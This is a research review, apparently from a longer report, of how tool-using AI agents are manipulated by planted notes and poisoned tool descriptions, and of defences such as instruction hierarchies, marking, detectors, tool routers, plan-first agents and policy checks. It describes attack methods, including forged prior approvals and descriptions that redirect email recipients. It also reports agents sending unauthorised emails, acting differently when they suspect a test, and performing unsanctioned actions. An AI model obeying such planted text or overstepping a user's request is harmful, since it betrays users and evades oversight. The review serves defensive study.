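An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources that may instruct a model. Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024. OpenAI's current version puts the system message from the model's provider first, then the application developer's message, then the user's, and finally the results that tools return. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule as a procedure. It starts with every possible response and works down the ranking. At each level, it keeps only the responses that satisfy that level's instructions. If none would be left, it ignores the conflicting instructions instead. With Cᵢ as the set of responses that satisfy level i, the set still allowed after that level is

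Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Taken literally, this rule would not protect the travel agent. The user's request allows a call to either RouteSearch or FareSearch, and the sentence in the guide doesn't conflict with any higher-ranking instruction, so the agent would follow it. Even an instruction to email the itinerary to a stranger is compatible with finding a flight, unless a higher-ranking message forbids it. The model probably learns more than this rule in training, since the researchers class tool results as untrusted and show the trained model ignoring an instruction in one. But training on conflicting instructions may still leave a model easy to steer with a note that doesn't conflict with its other instructions.

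Each training task combines a high-ranking instruction, such as to keep a PIN secret or include a certain word, with an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. An attacker model writes a message for the slot, tries it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times. A short program checks each answer against the high-ranking instruction, and reinforcement learning makes the passing answers more likely. The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a failure reflects the attack rather than the task's difficulty. Some tasks also penalise refusals of harmless requests, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything that mentions a password.

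The table compares GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, before and after this training. Robustness is the share of prompts in which the model obeyed the highest-ranking instruction despite a conflicting one.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, average over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Robustness when developer and user conflict | 83% | 95% |
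| Robustness when system and developer conflict | 86% | 86% |
| Score on graduate-level science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

This is the best available evidence that training affects resistance, because both versions started as the same model. A control version with the same amount of unrelated reinforcement learning would strengthen it. The evidence on agents is weaker. The trained model reached the top of OpenAI's internal test of injections in tool results, but that test used fixed attacks. In Guo and colleagues' comparison of injection surfaces, the untrained GPT-5-mini had already resisted every fixed note in the tool-use tasks.

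The hierarchy might also explain why some models follow instructions in tool descriptions but ignore them in tool results. The original ranking places tool definitions at the top, in the system message, and tool results at the bottom. A model that learned this ranking well could treat the same sentence as an order in a tool description and as data in a tool result. In the tests by Sakib and colleagues, GPT-5.4 fits this pattern. But the ranking can't be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemini 3 Flash fits the pattern too, and OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 shows the reverse.

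### Adversarial training and what outsiders can infer

Adversarial training uses examples of attacks to teach a model to resist them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that after Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 this way, the success rate of three automated attacks fell by about 47% on average. The attacks also succeeded less often in a calendar scenario that was not in the training data, which suggests that the model learned more than the particular examples. The largest drop was for an attack that searches for strings of random-looking tokens.

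Google also reports a larger reduction for a collection of attacks that succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. But those attacks had been optimised for Gemini 2.0, and attacks built for one model often work much less well on another, regardless of its training. The 47% reduction is a better guide because it comes from attacks that adapted to the model being tested.

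Despite this training, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in the 2026 public competition. A developer's use of adversarial training is therefore a poor guide to how its model will rank. The amount of training and the range of attacks in it presumably matter more, and outsiders seldom know either.

Comparisons between companies are weak evidence about training because Claude, GPT and Gemini models differ in size, data, methods and sometimes harness, all at once. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in web environments held out from training, which implies that the model trained on similar ones. Such training could well explain recent Claude models' strong results, but to establish that, researchers would need to test a version of the same model without it.

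A good score is also harder to interpret when a model's training is undisclosed. GPT-5.4 followed none of the notes written from three standard templates but a third of those written by a trained attacker. It may have seen the templates in training, or it may have learned a general rule that is too weak to stop better attacks.

### More capable models

*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tests how well models avoid misleading tools. A canary tool is an altered copy of a real tool that is wrong for the task in one way. For example, it may return old data, cover only one city, or require a key that the agent doesn't have. Eight models each worked through 120 tasks three times, choosing from 12 ordinary tools and the canaries for that task. The canary rate is the share of a model's tool calls that went to canaries, averaged over tasks.

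| Model | Tier | Canary rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Frontier | 1.0% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Middle | 3.4% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Middle | 4.1% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Frontier | 4.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | Frontier | 17.8% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | Small | 29.1% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | Middle | 31.1% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small | 37.8% | 23% |

Capability doesn't appear to be decisive, despite the roughly 36-fold spread between Opus and Llama. Four models in the middle of the table completed nearly the same share of tasks, between 61% and 64%, but their canary rates ranged from 4.1% to 31.1%. The two Claude models did best regardless of tier, which might reflect Anthropic's training. However, the study included only two models from each of the three companies, too few to properly separate the company's influence from the tier's.

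The six commercial models called canary tools whose descriptions exaggerated their abilities in 21.6% of the tasks that included one. They called the other five kinds of canary in only 0.8% to 9.4% of tasks. When asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 chose a converter advertised as more advanced over the ordinary one. After Anand and Chattaraj toned down the exaggerated claims, GPT-4.1 still called this kind of canary in 49.2% of tasks, down from 57.9%. A supplier's claim that FareSearch is the more powerful search tool could have a similar effect, even if it is modestly worded.

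Capability seems to have the opposite effect when a tool's description contains an instruction. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models were often easier to manipulate. The benchmark adds one poisoned tool description to the genuine tools of 45 live MCP servers. The description contains an instruction to misuse a legitimate tool, for instance by changing the recipient of an email, and the attack succeeds if the agent complies. Across 20 model configurations, the attack success rate averaged 36.5% and ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with reasoning off to 72.8% for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

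Three models took both tests, and their order nearly reverses.

| Model | Canary rate | ASR in MCPTox |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.1% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1% | 41.8% with reasoning, 14.0% without |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 14.1% |

A plausible reason is that careful reading makes a model better at avoiding canaries but also better at carrying out poisoned descriptions. A model avoids a canary by noticing that the description doesn't suit the task. Carrying out a poisoned description also takes skill, because the model has to notice when the instruction applies, pick a different tool and fill in the right arguments. Llama may be too weak to do either reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash can do both, and its ability to follow complicated instructions helps an attacker unless it has also learned which instructions to distrust.

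Even within MCPTox, a model's size doesn't reliably predict its resistance. Among Qwen3 models with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter version was the hardest to poison and the 32-billion version the easiest, with the smallest and largest in between. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, had an ASR of 61.8%, far above the 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness in the public competition.

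Whether larger models resist better can also depend on where the hostile text enters. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested a family of reasoning models in several sizes with text designed to make them produce harmful answers. Larger models resisted better than smaller ones when the text was in the input, but worse when the researchers inserted it into the model's own reasoning. Capability alone therefore doesn't predict resistance, because it helps a model both recognise an attack and carry one out.

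### Agents that don't read the note

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, GPT-4o-mini followed a note in the first tool result in 12 of 20 trials, and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in none. But Haiku made no tool calls in nine of its 20 trials, so it could have read the note and not followed it in only the other 11.

Haiku tended to answer without calling tools even when there was no attack. With no note planted, it did so for nine of the 20 requests, compared with two for GPT-4o-mini. In one calendar trial, Haiku described the user's meetings for the week without opening the calendar. Skipping the calendar protects an agent from anything written in it, but the user gets an answer with no basis.

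The models still differ when only the trials with tool calls are counted. GPT-4o-mini followed 12 of the 18 notes it read (67%), and Haiku followed none in 11 trials. Chance would rarely produce such a gap. Haiku's resistance is less certain than the headline figure implies, though, because zero in 11 is compatible with a true rate of up to 24%, compared with 14% for zero in 20. The researchers also inferred exposure from the number of tool calls, so Haiku may have missed the note in some of the 11 trials.

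### Ignored and refused notes

When an agent reads a planted note and the attack fails, the agent has usually ignored the note, meaning it neither acted on it nor rejected it. Guo and colleagues classified these failed attacks in their tool-use tasks. GPT-4o ignored the note in 81.3% of them, refused it in 0.7%, and tried to comply but failed in the rest. GPT-5.4 ignored the note in 66.8% and refused it in 33.2%.

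These shares leave out the successful attacks. If they apply to the same runs as the success rates, GPT-4o refused about 0.4% of all the notes it read and GPT-5.4 about 33%. The rise fits the training explanation, because a model trained on attacks should be better at identifying them. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that training caused the rise.

An ignored note is harder to interpret. The model may have recognised the attack without mentioning it, treated the note as ordinary information, or paid no attention to it. With FareSearch, the model may also have considered the suggestion but preferred RouteSearch by a wide decision margin. A better-written note could overcome some of these more easily than others, but they all look the same in a log of tool calls. The user also gets no warning when an agent ignores a note, so the note stays in the document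 for the next agent to read.

Refusals made up an even smaller share of failed attacks in MCPTox. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. In 18.9% of failed attacks, the agent called the poisoned tool. The benchmark counts these as failures because the planted instruction was to misuse a different tool, but the poisoned tool's description had still influenced the agent's choice. A model with many failures of this kind is less resistant than its attack success rate implies.

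### Does reasoning help?

A model that reasons before acting may detect that an instruction doesn't belong. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) describes the expectation that such a model will analyse the injected command, identify it as an anomaly or a violation of its instructions, and reject it.

MCPTox found the opposite in the most direct test, which compared each Qwen3 model with reasoning on and with reasoning off.

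| Model | ASR with reasoning off | ASR with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size and for all three kinds of attack in the benchmark. Competence is again the likely reason, because these attacks require the model to connect the user's request with a condition in another tool's description, and reasoning helps it do so. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues inserted a short phrase about the trigger into a model's reasoning, an attack that had been failing began to work.

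Evidence that reasoning helps models resist injection comes from less controlled comparisons. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found that generic prompt injections succeeded 58.2% of the time against reasoning models and 67.4% against others. Attacks that add a suffix to the prompt succeeded more often against reasoning models, at 29.9% compared with 7.7% for the rest. The two groups contained different models, so neither difference isolates the effect of reasoning. In the 2026 competition, attack success rates against the three models that ran with reasoning on were 1.3%, 4.8% and 8.5%, which covers most of the range for all 13 models.

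Reasoning may strengthen whatever the model has learned to do with untrusted text, which would reconcile these results. A model trained to look for planted instructions could use the extra steps to find them, while a model without that training could use them to carry the instructions out. Nobody has tested this directly by switching reasoning on and off before and after injection training. The Qwen3 comparison covers only poisoned descriptions and a single model family from 2025, so the result may not hold for notes in documents or for newer models. It also doesn't vary the length of the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether a model that already reasons would benefit from reasoning for longer.

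### Do models behave better when they suspect a test?

A model might resist planted notes when it recognises a test but follow them in real use. The available evidence comes from tests of other unsafe behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) had language models control simulated robots in hazardous tasks and searched their visible reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning showed such signs and in 39% of the rest. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed these signs.

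This is a correlation, and the tasks that look most like tests may also have the most obvious dangers. Suspicion doesn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, guessed that it was supposed to pour a liquid, and poured it. The method also can't compare all models equally. The reasoning summaries from Claude Fable 5.2 contained no sign of suspicion, but a summary can leave things out, and the GPT models returned too little reasoning to judge.

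A model might also be less careful when it recognises a simulation, since nothing real is at stake. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that OpenAI's Astra often questioned whether parts of its environment were simulated and correctly pointed out inaccuracies. The institute suggests this may partly explain why unsanctioned actions became more frequent across models. It still considers Astra's behaviour concerning and says the effect of such awareness needs more study.

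The closest evidence for tool selection is an unplanned result from early runs of the canary study, in which the tools returned obvious placeholder text. The stronger models identified the results as artificial and stopped the task, so they had fewer chances to call a canary and looked safer. Anand and Chattaraj replaced the placeholders with realistic data before the main experiment. Injection tests with crude simulated tools could also make strong models look safer, even if those models would follow a note in a convincing document.

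### Predicting susceptibility from a short test

If resistance is a stable property of a model, a short test should predict how the model behaves in a longer task. Usman (2026) examined this in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, using one-sided evidence instead of planted instructions. Models read short opinions about remote work and then made six company decisions on topics such as office investment and hiring. The selection of opinions was slanted, but each one was ordinary on its own, like the sentence about FareSearch, so a filter would have no malicious text to remove.

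Every decision had an office-centred option (scored 0), a mixed option (1) and a remote-centred option (2). For each model and decision, the effect of the evidence is

Δ = average of (score after office-leaning opinions − score after remote-leaning opinions),

taken over 20 matched pairs of runs. A value of 0 means that the slant made no difference on average, and −2 means that it always moved the model from one extreme to the other. Usman measured Δ with five opinions and used it, unchanged, as the prediction for a context of 45 different opinions.

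The main test covered three open-weight models that were not used to develop the method, giving 18 combinations of model and decision. The five-opinion and 45-opinion effects had a rank correlation of 0.855, where 1 would mean an identical order. Predictions were off by 0.167 on average, compared with 0.436 when assuming no effect and 0.369 when using the average effect on other models for the same decision. The short test therefore detected something about the particular model, beyond how easy each decision is to influence.

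| Model and decision | Effect of 5 opinions | Effect of 45 opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4, work location | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| Granite 4, exceptions to the policy | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| LFM2.5, performance reviews | −0.45 | −0.60 |
| LFM2.5, office investment | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Apertus, work location | −0.90 | −0.85 |
| Apertus, team design | −0.05 | −0.35 |

The table also shows why a single susceptibility score per model can mislead. The slant moved Granite 4 by a full step on work location and hardly at all on exceptions. A model may resist because its preference in a particular decision is strong, as the margin account predicts. In a separate experiment, Gemma 4 chose the mixed option in all 300 runs, whatever the selection or order of the opinions. It had also chosen that option in all 50 runs without any evidence, so the result doesn't show whether Gemma would be as steady in a decision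 where it had no clear favourite.

The short test missed some risks. With a threshold of 0.20 for a meaningful effect, the longer context affected all nine combinations that the test flagged, but also four of the nine that it cleared, so a clean result is only weak evidence of safety. The short test was also a less certain predictor when the opinions arrived as a single set of retrieved documents instead of a feed that the model scrolled through. Across seven models, its correlation with the effect of the document set was 0.631, which could be chance (p = 0.071). A model's susceptibility to the full feed was a better predictor of its susceptibility to the document set (0.75, p = 0.033). Warning the models that an untrusted system had picked the documents barely reduced the effect, so they probably weren't swayed just because they assumed the selection was fair.

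These results concern only synthetic opinions on one subject, with no planted instructions and no choice between tools. It is unknown whether five test notes would predict how a model responds to notes about FareSearch. Usman also tested three versions of GPT-5.6 inside Codex, OpenAI's agent software. The short test again ranked the effects well (0.951), but the effects of 45 opinions were small, and none was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The smaller effects could come from the models' size, their training or the software around them, which the study's design can't separate.

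## What reduces the effect, and what does it cost?

In Usman's tests, warning models that an untrusted system had chosen the text they read barely reduced that text's influence. Stronger defences include training the model, shortening its list of tools, making it plan before it reads, and checking its calls with separate software. Most of these target overt commands, so they should protect the travel agent better from a note that asks it to email the itinerary to a stranger than from one that recommends FareSearch. The effects in the table are inferred from how each defence works, not measured in tests.

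| Defence | Note asks for the itinerary by email | Note recommends FareSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the guide as untrusted | Works less often | May still work as information |
| Training on separated inputs | Works less often | May still work as information |
| Screening the guide for injections | Fails if it resembles known attacks | Probably passes |
| Offering fewer tools | Fails if the email tool is missing | Fails only if FareSearch is missing |
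| Planning before reading | Can't add an email to the plan | Can't change a choice already made |
| Checking calls against a policy | Fails if the policy forbids the email | Passes if the policy permits both search tools |

### Marking untrusted text

A method called spotlighting puts markers around outside text, or between its words, and tells the model to treat that text only as data. In its original test, which used a fixed set of attacks, spotlighting cut attack success on GPT models from above 50% to below 2%, as Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) note in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*.

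Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *NetInjectBench*, a test of agents that help run computer networks. The agent receives a task with a ticket, alert or log that may contain planted text, then proposes one tool call. Across 240 attacks on three small models, marking lowered the rate of unsafe actions from 82.5% to 18.3%. The rate fell from 58.8% to 1.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 96.3% to 48.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. With marking, plausible attacks such as fake approvals still worked 28.3% of the time, and crude ones 8.3%.

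Marking can also make models worse at ordinary tasks. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDojo. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 85% of tasks without marking and 62.5% with it. GLM-4.7's completion rate fell only from 87.5% to 85%.

Even a model that respects the markers may call FareSearch, because it can act on the note as information.

### Training on separated inputs

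Like StruQ, SecAlign trains a model to follow instructions only in the part of the input reserved for them. It uses pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer the one that ignores a command planted in the data. In their review of earlier work, Aljumaily and colleagues report that later tests found both methods fail against adaptive attacks and make the model less useful.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested a different weakness. They compared Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama that has had this training, on 4,200 pairs of professional emails. The emails in each pair differ in one clause. In one email, the clause claims that the assistant already has authority to reply, and in the other it is neutral, for example saying that an automated reply would be fine. The user asks either for a summary, in which case the agent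 should send nothing, or for replies. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

| Model | Summary requested, neutral clause | Summary requested, authority claimed | Replies requested, neutral clause | Replies requested, authority claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign sent far more unauthorised replies than the model it came from. The claim of authority added only three to four percentage points for either model, so the main problem was that both models went beyond the user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign may have learned to resist particular injection patterns, or to expect a simpler setting where outside text never justifies an action.

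SecAlign was also worse than Llama at warning the user. The researchers gave both models 4,300 injections written by people and asked for a summary that flagged anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. These results concern one training method on one model. A different method, instruction-hierarchy training, made GPT-5-Mini more resistant with a modest loss in chat quality.

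### Screening text for injections

A screening program reads outside text before the agent acts on it and stops the task if it finds an injection. Two of Meta's detectors performed close to chance (an AUROC of 0.5) at distinguishing authority claims from neutral clauses in the paired emails. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. The emails contained none of the override phrases that such detectors are trained to find. A better detector might recognise claims of prior approval, but it couldn't determine from the email whether they were true, so it would also block genuine approvals.

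False alarms can stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. In the AgentDojo tests by Ying and colleagues, a detector built on the small language model DeBERTa lowered GPT-4o's completion of ordinary tasks from 85% to 40%. The detector cut the success rate of the most effective of seven attacks from 45.1% to 3.6%, but with it in place, GPT-4o completed at most about a quarter of users' tasks under any of the seven attacks.

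The sentence about FareSearch contains little that a detector could flag, and a detector strict enough to remove it would also remove the travel office's honest advice.

### Offering fewer tools

An agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested this in a small pilot with an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B, using six tasks and 108 attacked runs per set-up. Attacks through tool results succeeded in 14.8% of runs when the agent saw every tool, and in 9.3% when it searched for tools and called them from scripts. None succeeded when a router, a separate model that picks the tools for each task, cut the list to about 2.4 tools. Rai attributes this mainly to the attacker's tools being off the list. The zero is a weak estimate because the pilot had so few tasks and only one style of attack ever worked.

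The router also reads tool descriptions, so it can be attacked too. Rai added one poisoned tool with a description that included an order to select it for every task. A router built by prompting a general language model listed the tool in all 39 tasks. Two softer descriptions never worked on this router. A router trained to score each tool separately still listed the tool with the forceful description in 62% of tasks. The agent did not necessarily call the tool when it was listed.

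Short lists can leave out tools the agent needs. In exploratory tests, the search that feeds the router found every necessary tool for only 65% of tasks when the catalogue had 200 tools, and for 44% when it had 2,000. Rai therefore let the agent return to the full catalogue when the list failed, which also restores the tools the list had kept from an attacker. The trained router added about 1.6 seconds per decision.

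For the travel agent, a router would probably drop the email tool. It would have no obvious basis for dropping either flight search, and if it kept only one, the choice could depend on the suppliers' descriptions.

### Planning before reading

If the agent chooses its tools before it opens the travel guide, the guide can't influence the choice. Girrens and Wang (2026) built an agent on this principle, *SPA*, which works in three stages:

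1. A planner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a complete plan before any tool runs.
2. A checker follows each piece of data through the plan and rejects the plan if data would reach a tool that shouldn't receive it.
3. A fixed program carries out the plan. The planner never sees the results, and a separate model without tools extracts any information the plan needs from them.

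The checker gives every value a confidentiality level C and an integrity level I, which measures how far its source can be trusted. A value made from two others gets the higher confidentiality and the lower integrity. If the levels form a simple ranking, a tool may receive a value only if

C(value) ≤ highest C the tool may receive, and I(value) ≥ lowest I the tool accepts.

For the travel agent, the plan might be to read the guide, call RouteSearch for Lisbon to Oslo on 12 May, and show the results. The route and date come from the user, so the search passes the check. But suppose the user asks for the cheapest fare class the guide allows. The fare class then comes from an untrusted document, and the checker would reject the plan if RouteSearch requires trusted input. It would also reject a plan to call FareSearch only if the guide recommends it, because a step that depends on an untrusted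 condition inherits the condition's low integrity.

Girrens and Wang tested *SPA* with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attacks.

| Version of *SPA* | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate (ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees the tool list, no data checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Planner sees the tool list, data checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool list hidden, no data checks | 14.1% | 0.0% |
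| Tool list hidden, data checks | 6.7% | 0.0% |

With the tool list visible, planning first left only four successful attacks, all in the banking suite. The data checks stopped those four but lowered task completion by 24 percentage points, mostly because ordinary tasks often use outside information in later actions. The comparison includes only versions of *SPA*, so it doesn't show how many tasks the same model would complete, or how many attacks would succeed, if it ran as an ordinary agent. Planning first need not reduce task completion this much. CaMeL, an earlier system that also separates planning from untrusted data, solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Aljumaily and colleagues.

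In the versions that show the planner the tool list, FareSearch's supplier can still influence the planner through its tool description. Hiding the list prevents this during planning. The planner instead describes the tool it needs, and a later step looks for a match among the installed tools. That matching step failed in about 75% of runs, and it presumably still relies on text the suppliers wrote.

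### Checking each call outside the model

A policy check is a small program that compares each tool call the model proposes with fixed rules, then runs or blocks it. The program doesn't interpret the planted text, so a more persuasive note is no more likely to get a forbidden call through.

Aljumaily and colleagues compared several such policies. The simplest lists the permitted tools, and others also check arguments, such as an email's recipient. The strictest, a task-bound policy, permits only the calls needed for the user's request and limits where confidential data can go. It would let the travel agent search for flights from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 May but not send an email.

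They ran 13 tasks on two real models, with 156 attacks and 78 ordinary runs for each defence and model. In the table, "attacks" is the share of attacks in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and "tasks" is the share of ordinary runs it completed.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B, attacks | Qwen2.5-1.5B, tasks | Qwen2.5-7B, attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
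| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| Warning and marking | 42% | 54% | 40% | 100% |
| Marking and a detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
| Strict argument checks | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
| Task-bound policy | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |

The task-bound policy stopped attacks but did not make the models more resistant to them, since they still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks. It also helped the smaller model complete more tasks by blocking that model's own unauthorised calls. The attacks that got through were all in one task, where the attacker wants a false status report and the policy lets the agent write the report whether or not it is true.

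The study's findings on persistent attackers and human approval come from a simulation, not from these models. In the worst case, where the simulated model always obeyed the attacker, 23% of attacks succeeded despite the task-bound policy, though none caused severe harm. Asking a person to approve riskier calls after the agent had read untrusted text lowered average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale, but added 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. Approval without a policy failed completely, because an attacker could keep asking until the reviewer made a mistake.

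These figures depend on assumptions about the reviewer's accuracy and fatigue, and tests on real models contradict another of the simulation's assumptions. In the simulation, repeated attempts weakened every prompt-based defence until attacks always succeeded, but on Qwen2.5-7B, marking and a detector stopped every attack. Those attacks were fixed in advance, so the detector's performance against an adaptive attacker is unknown.

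### The cost of blocking approved actions

A policy can be safe simply because it forbids too much, so *NetInjectBench* includes ten network changes with genuine approval, or 30 cases across the three models.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 100% |
| Second model as judge | 10.0% | Not tested |
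| Block on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Check against approval records | 0.0% | 100% |

Blocking the configuration tool prevented most unsafe actions but also stopped all 30 approved changes. The last defence looked up the approval in a separate system and compared the tool, device and change with the record. It scored perfectly largely because the test included no attack with a genuine approval record and didn't let the attacker forge one. In practice, this check would also block an emergency change that a manager had approved only in a chat message.

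Ying and colleagues used a second model, rather than fixed rules, to check tool calls. It receives the user's request, the proposed call and a short summary of earlier steps, but never the raw outside text. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match the request. If a call fails the check, the agent gets an explanation and one more try.

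With GPT-4o, using a checker that blocks calls and lets the agent try again lowered the success rate of the strongest attack from 45.1% to 0.7% and left ordinary task completion at 85%. Tasks from AgentDojo took about 1.4 times as long, even without an attack. Under indirect attack, the agent completed 66.7% of users' tasks when it could try again, compared with 13.3% when the checker could only block calls.

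### Will agents always fall for planted notes?

Approval records help because the text of a note is often not enough to tell whether the note is legitimate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument about the limits of defences on this problem. They use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the same flow of information can be right or wrong depending on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it contains and the terms on which it is shared.

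Suppose the travel office wrote the sentence about FareSearch in one case and a supplier planted it in another, and everything the agent can see is identical. The agent must then follow the sentence with the same probability, p, in both. It wrongly follows the supplier with probability p and wrongly ignores the travel office with probability 1 − p. The two error rates always add up to 1:

p + (1 − p) = 1.

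At least one of them is therefore 50% or higher, and training or better prompts can only exchange one error for the other.

The proof applies only where two such indistinguishable cases exist, so it doesn't support a literal "always". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it doesn't show such cases exist in every deployment. If the agent can check the guide's edit history and see who wrote the sentence, it can tell the cases apart. Even without that check, an agent that never follows unverified notes (p = 0) is never misled by a planted one, but it also ignores every genuine note. The proof shows that this trade-off is unavoidable wherever the agent can't verify a claim.

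How to settle that trade-off depends on the stakes. Let q be the share of such notes that are attacks, A the harm from following an attack, and B the cost of ignoring a genuine note. The expected cost is

q × A × p + (1 − q) × B × (1 − p).

This is lowest at p = 0 when qA is greater than (1 − q)B, and at p = 1 when it is smaller. If RouteSearch and FareSearch work equally well, ignoring a genuine recommendation does almost no harm, so the agent can ignore all recommendations. But ignoring a genuine approval for an urgent network repair could do a great deal of harm.

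The experiments show how convincing a false claim can be. In 150 scenarios, the user of an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had not authorised it to send anything. The original emails with authority claims got it to send a message in 0.67% of cases. An attack program that could revise its email up to 15 times, in three attempts, succeeded in 96.7% of cases, most often by forging an earlier message from the user. The best emails, unchanged, also succeeded in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. But the system prompt told the assistant to act directly without asking the user whether to send, which ruled out the simplest check.

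Clearer instructions can remove some of the ambiguity. In a test without an attacker, an email thread contained a task the user had authorised and an unapproved request to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.4 wrote to the contact in 34% of cases, but never did so when the user had said that outside messages needed sign-off. The same rule lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

### A biased choice between permitted tools

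A policy that permits both flight searches can't distinguish a FareSearch call caused by the note from one the model would have made anyway, because both have the right route and date. The second-model check that Ying and colleagues designed would presumably pass the call too, since the tool, the goal and the arguments all fit the request. Some systems track untrusted influence on the agent's whole context. One of these, FIDES, which Girrens and Wang describe, could in principle mark any call made after the agent reads the guide as possibly influenced, but it would do so even if the note had no effect.

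A more direct test is to remove the note and repeat the choice. Liao and colleagues deleted evidence this way to expose the influence of an outdated baggage preference. The judge in *NetInjectBench* also works without the planted text, but it checks whether a proposed call is safe, not which tool the model would otherwise have picked. A defence called MELON repeats the agent's run, but masks the user's request instead of the note. If the agent still makes the same call, outside text probably caused it. This works for a planted request to send an email, but it would probably miss the FareSearch note, because without the user's request the agent has little reason to search for flights.

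Rerunning the model once without the note would not be enough if the software samples the model's choices. In the earlier example, the model picks FareSearch half the time without the note and 90% of the time with it. A run with the note and a run without it differ half the time, but so do two runs without the note. To detect this shift reliably, a tester would need about 20 runs in each condition (for a 5% significance level and 80% power). For a shift from 50% to 60%, the tester would need nearly 400 in each. That many runs may be practical when auditing an agent but not before every flight search. A developer who can read the model's probabilities could compare them directly with far fewer runs.

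The agent could also skip the comparison and use the choice it makes without the outside text. This takes one extra model call and removes the guide's influence on the choice, including any honest advice from the travel office. Removing only the suspicious passage would keep more of the guide, but someone would first have to identify it.

Tool descriptions need a different solution, because the model can't choose between tools it knows nothing about. The developer could replace the suppliers' descriptions with neutral ones, or offer the model a single flight search and let ordinary software pick the supplier. The software could use RouteSearch unless the user asks for something else, or choose at random, as Blankenstein and colleagues did among tools that could do the same job. Then neither the note nor a supplier's boast could affect which supplier the agent uses. But the developer would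 have to establish that the tools are equivalent, and the agent could no longer pick FareSearch for an airline that RouteSearch doesn't cover.
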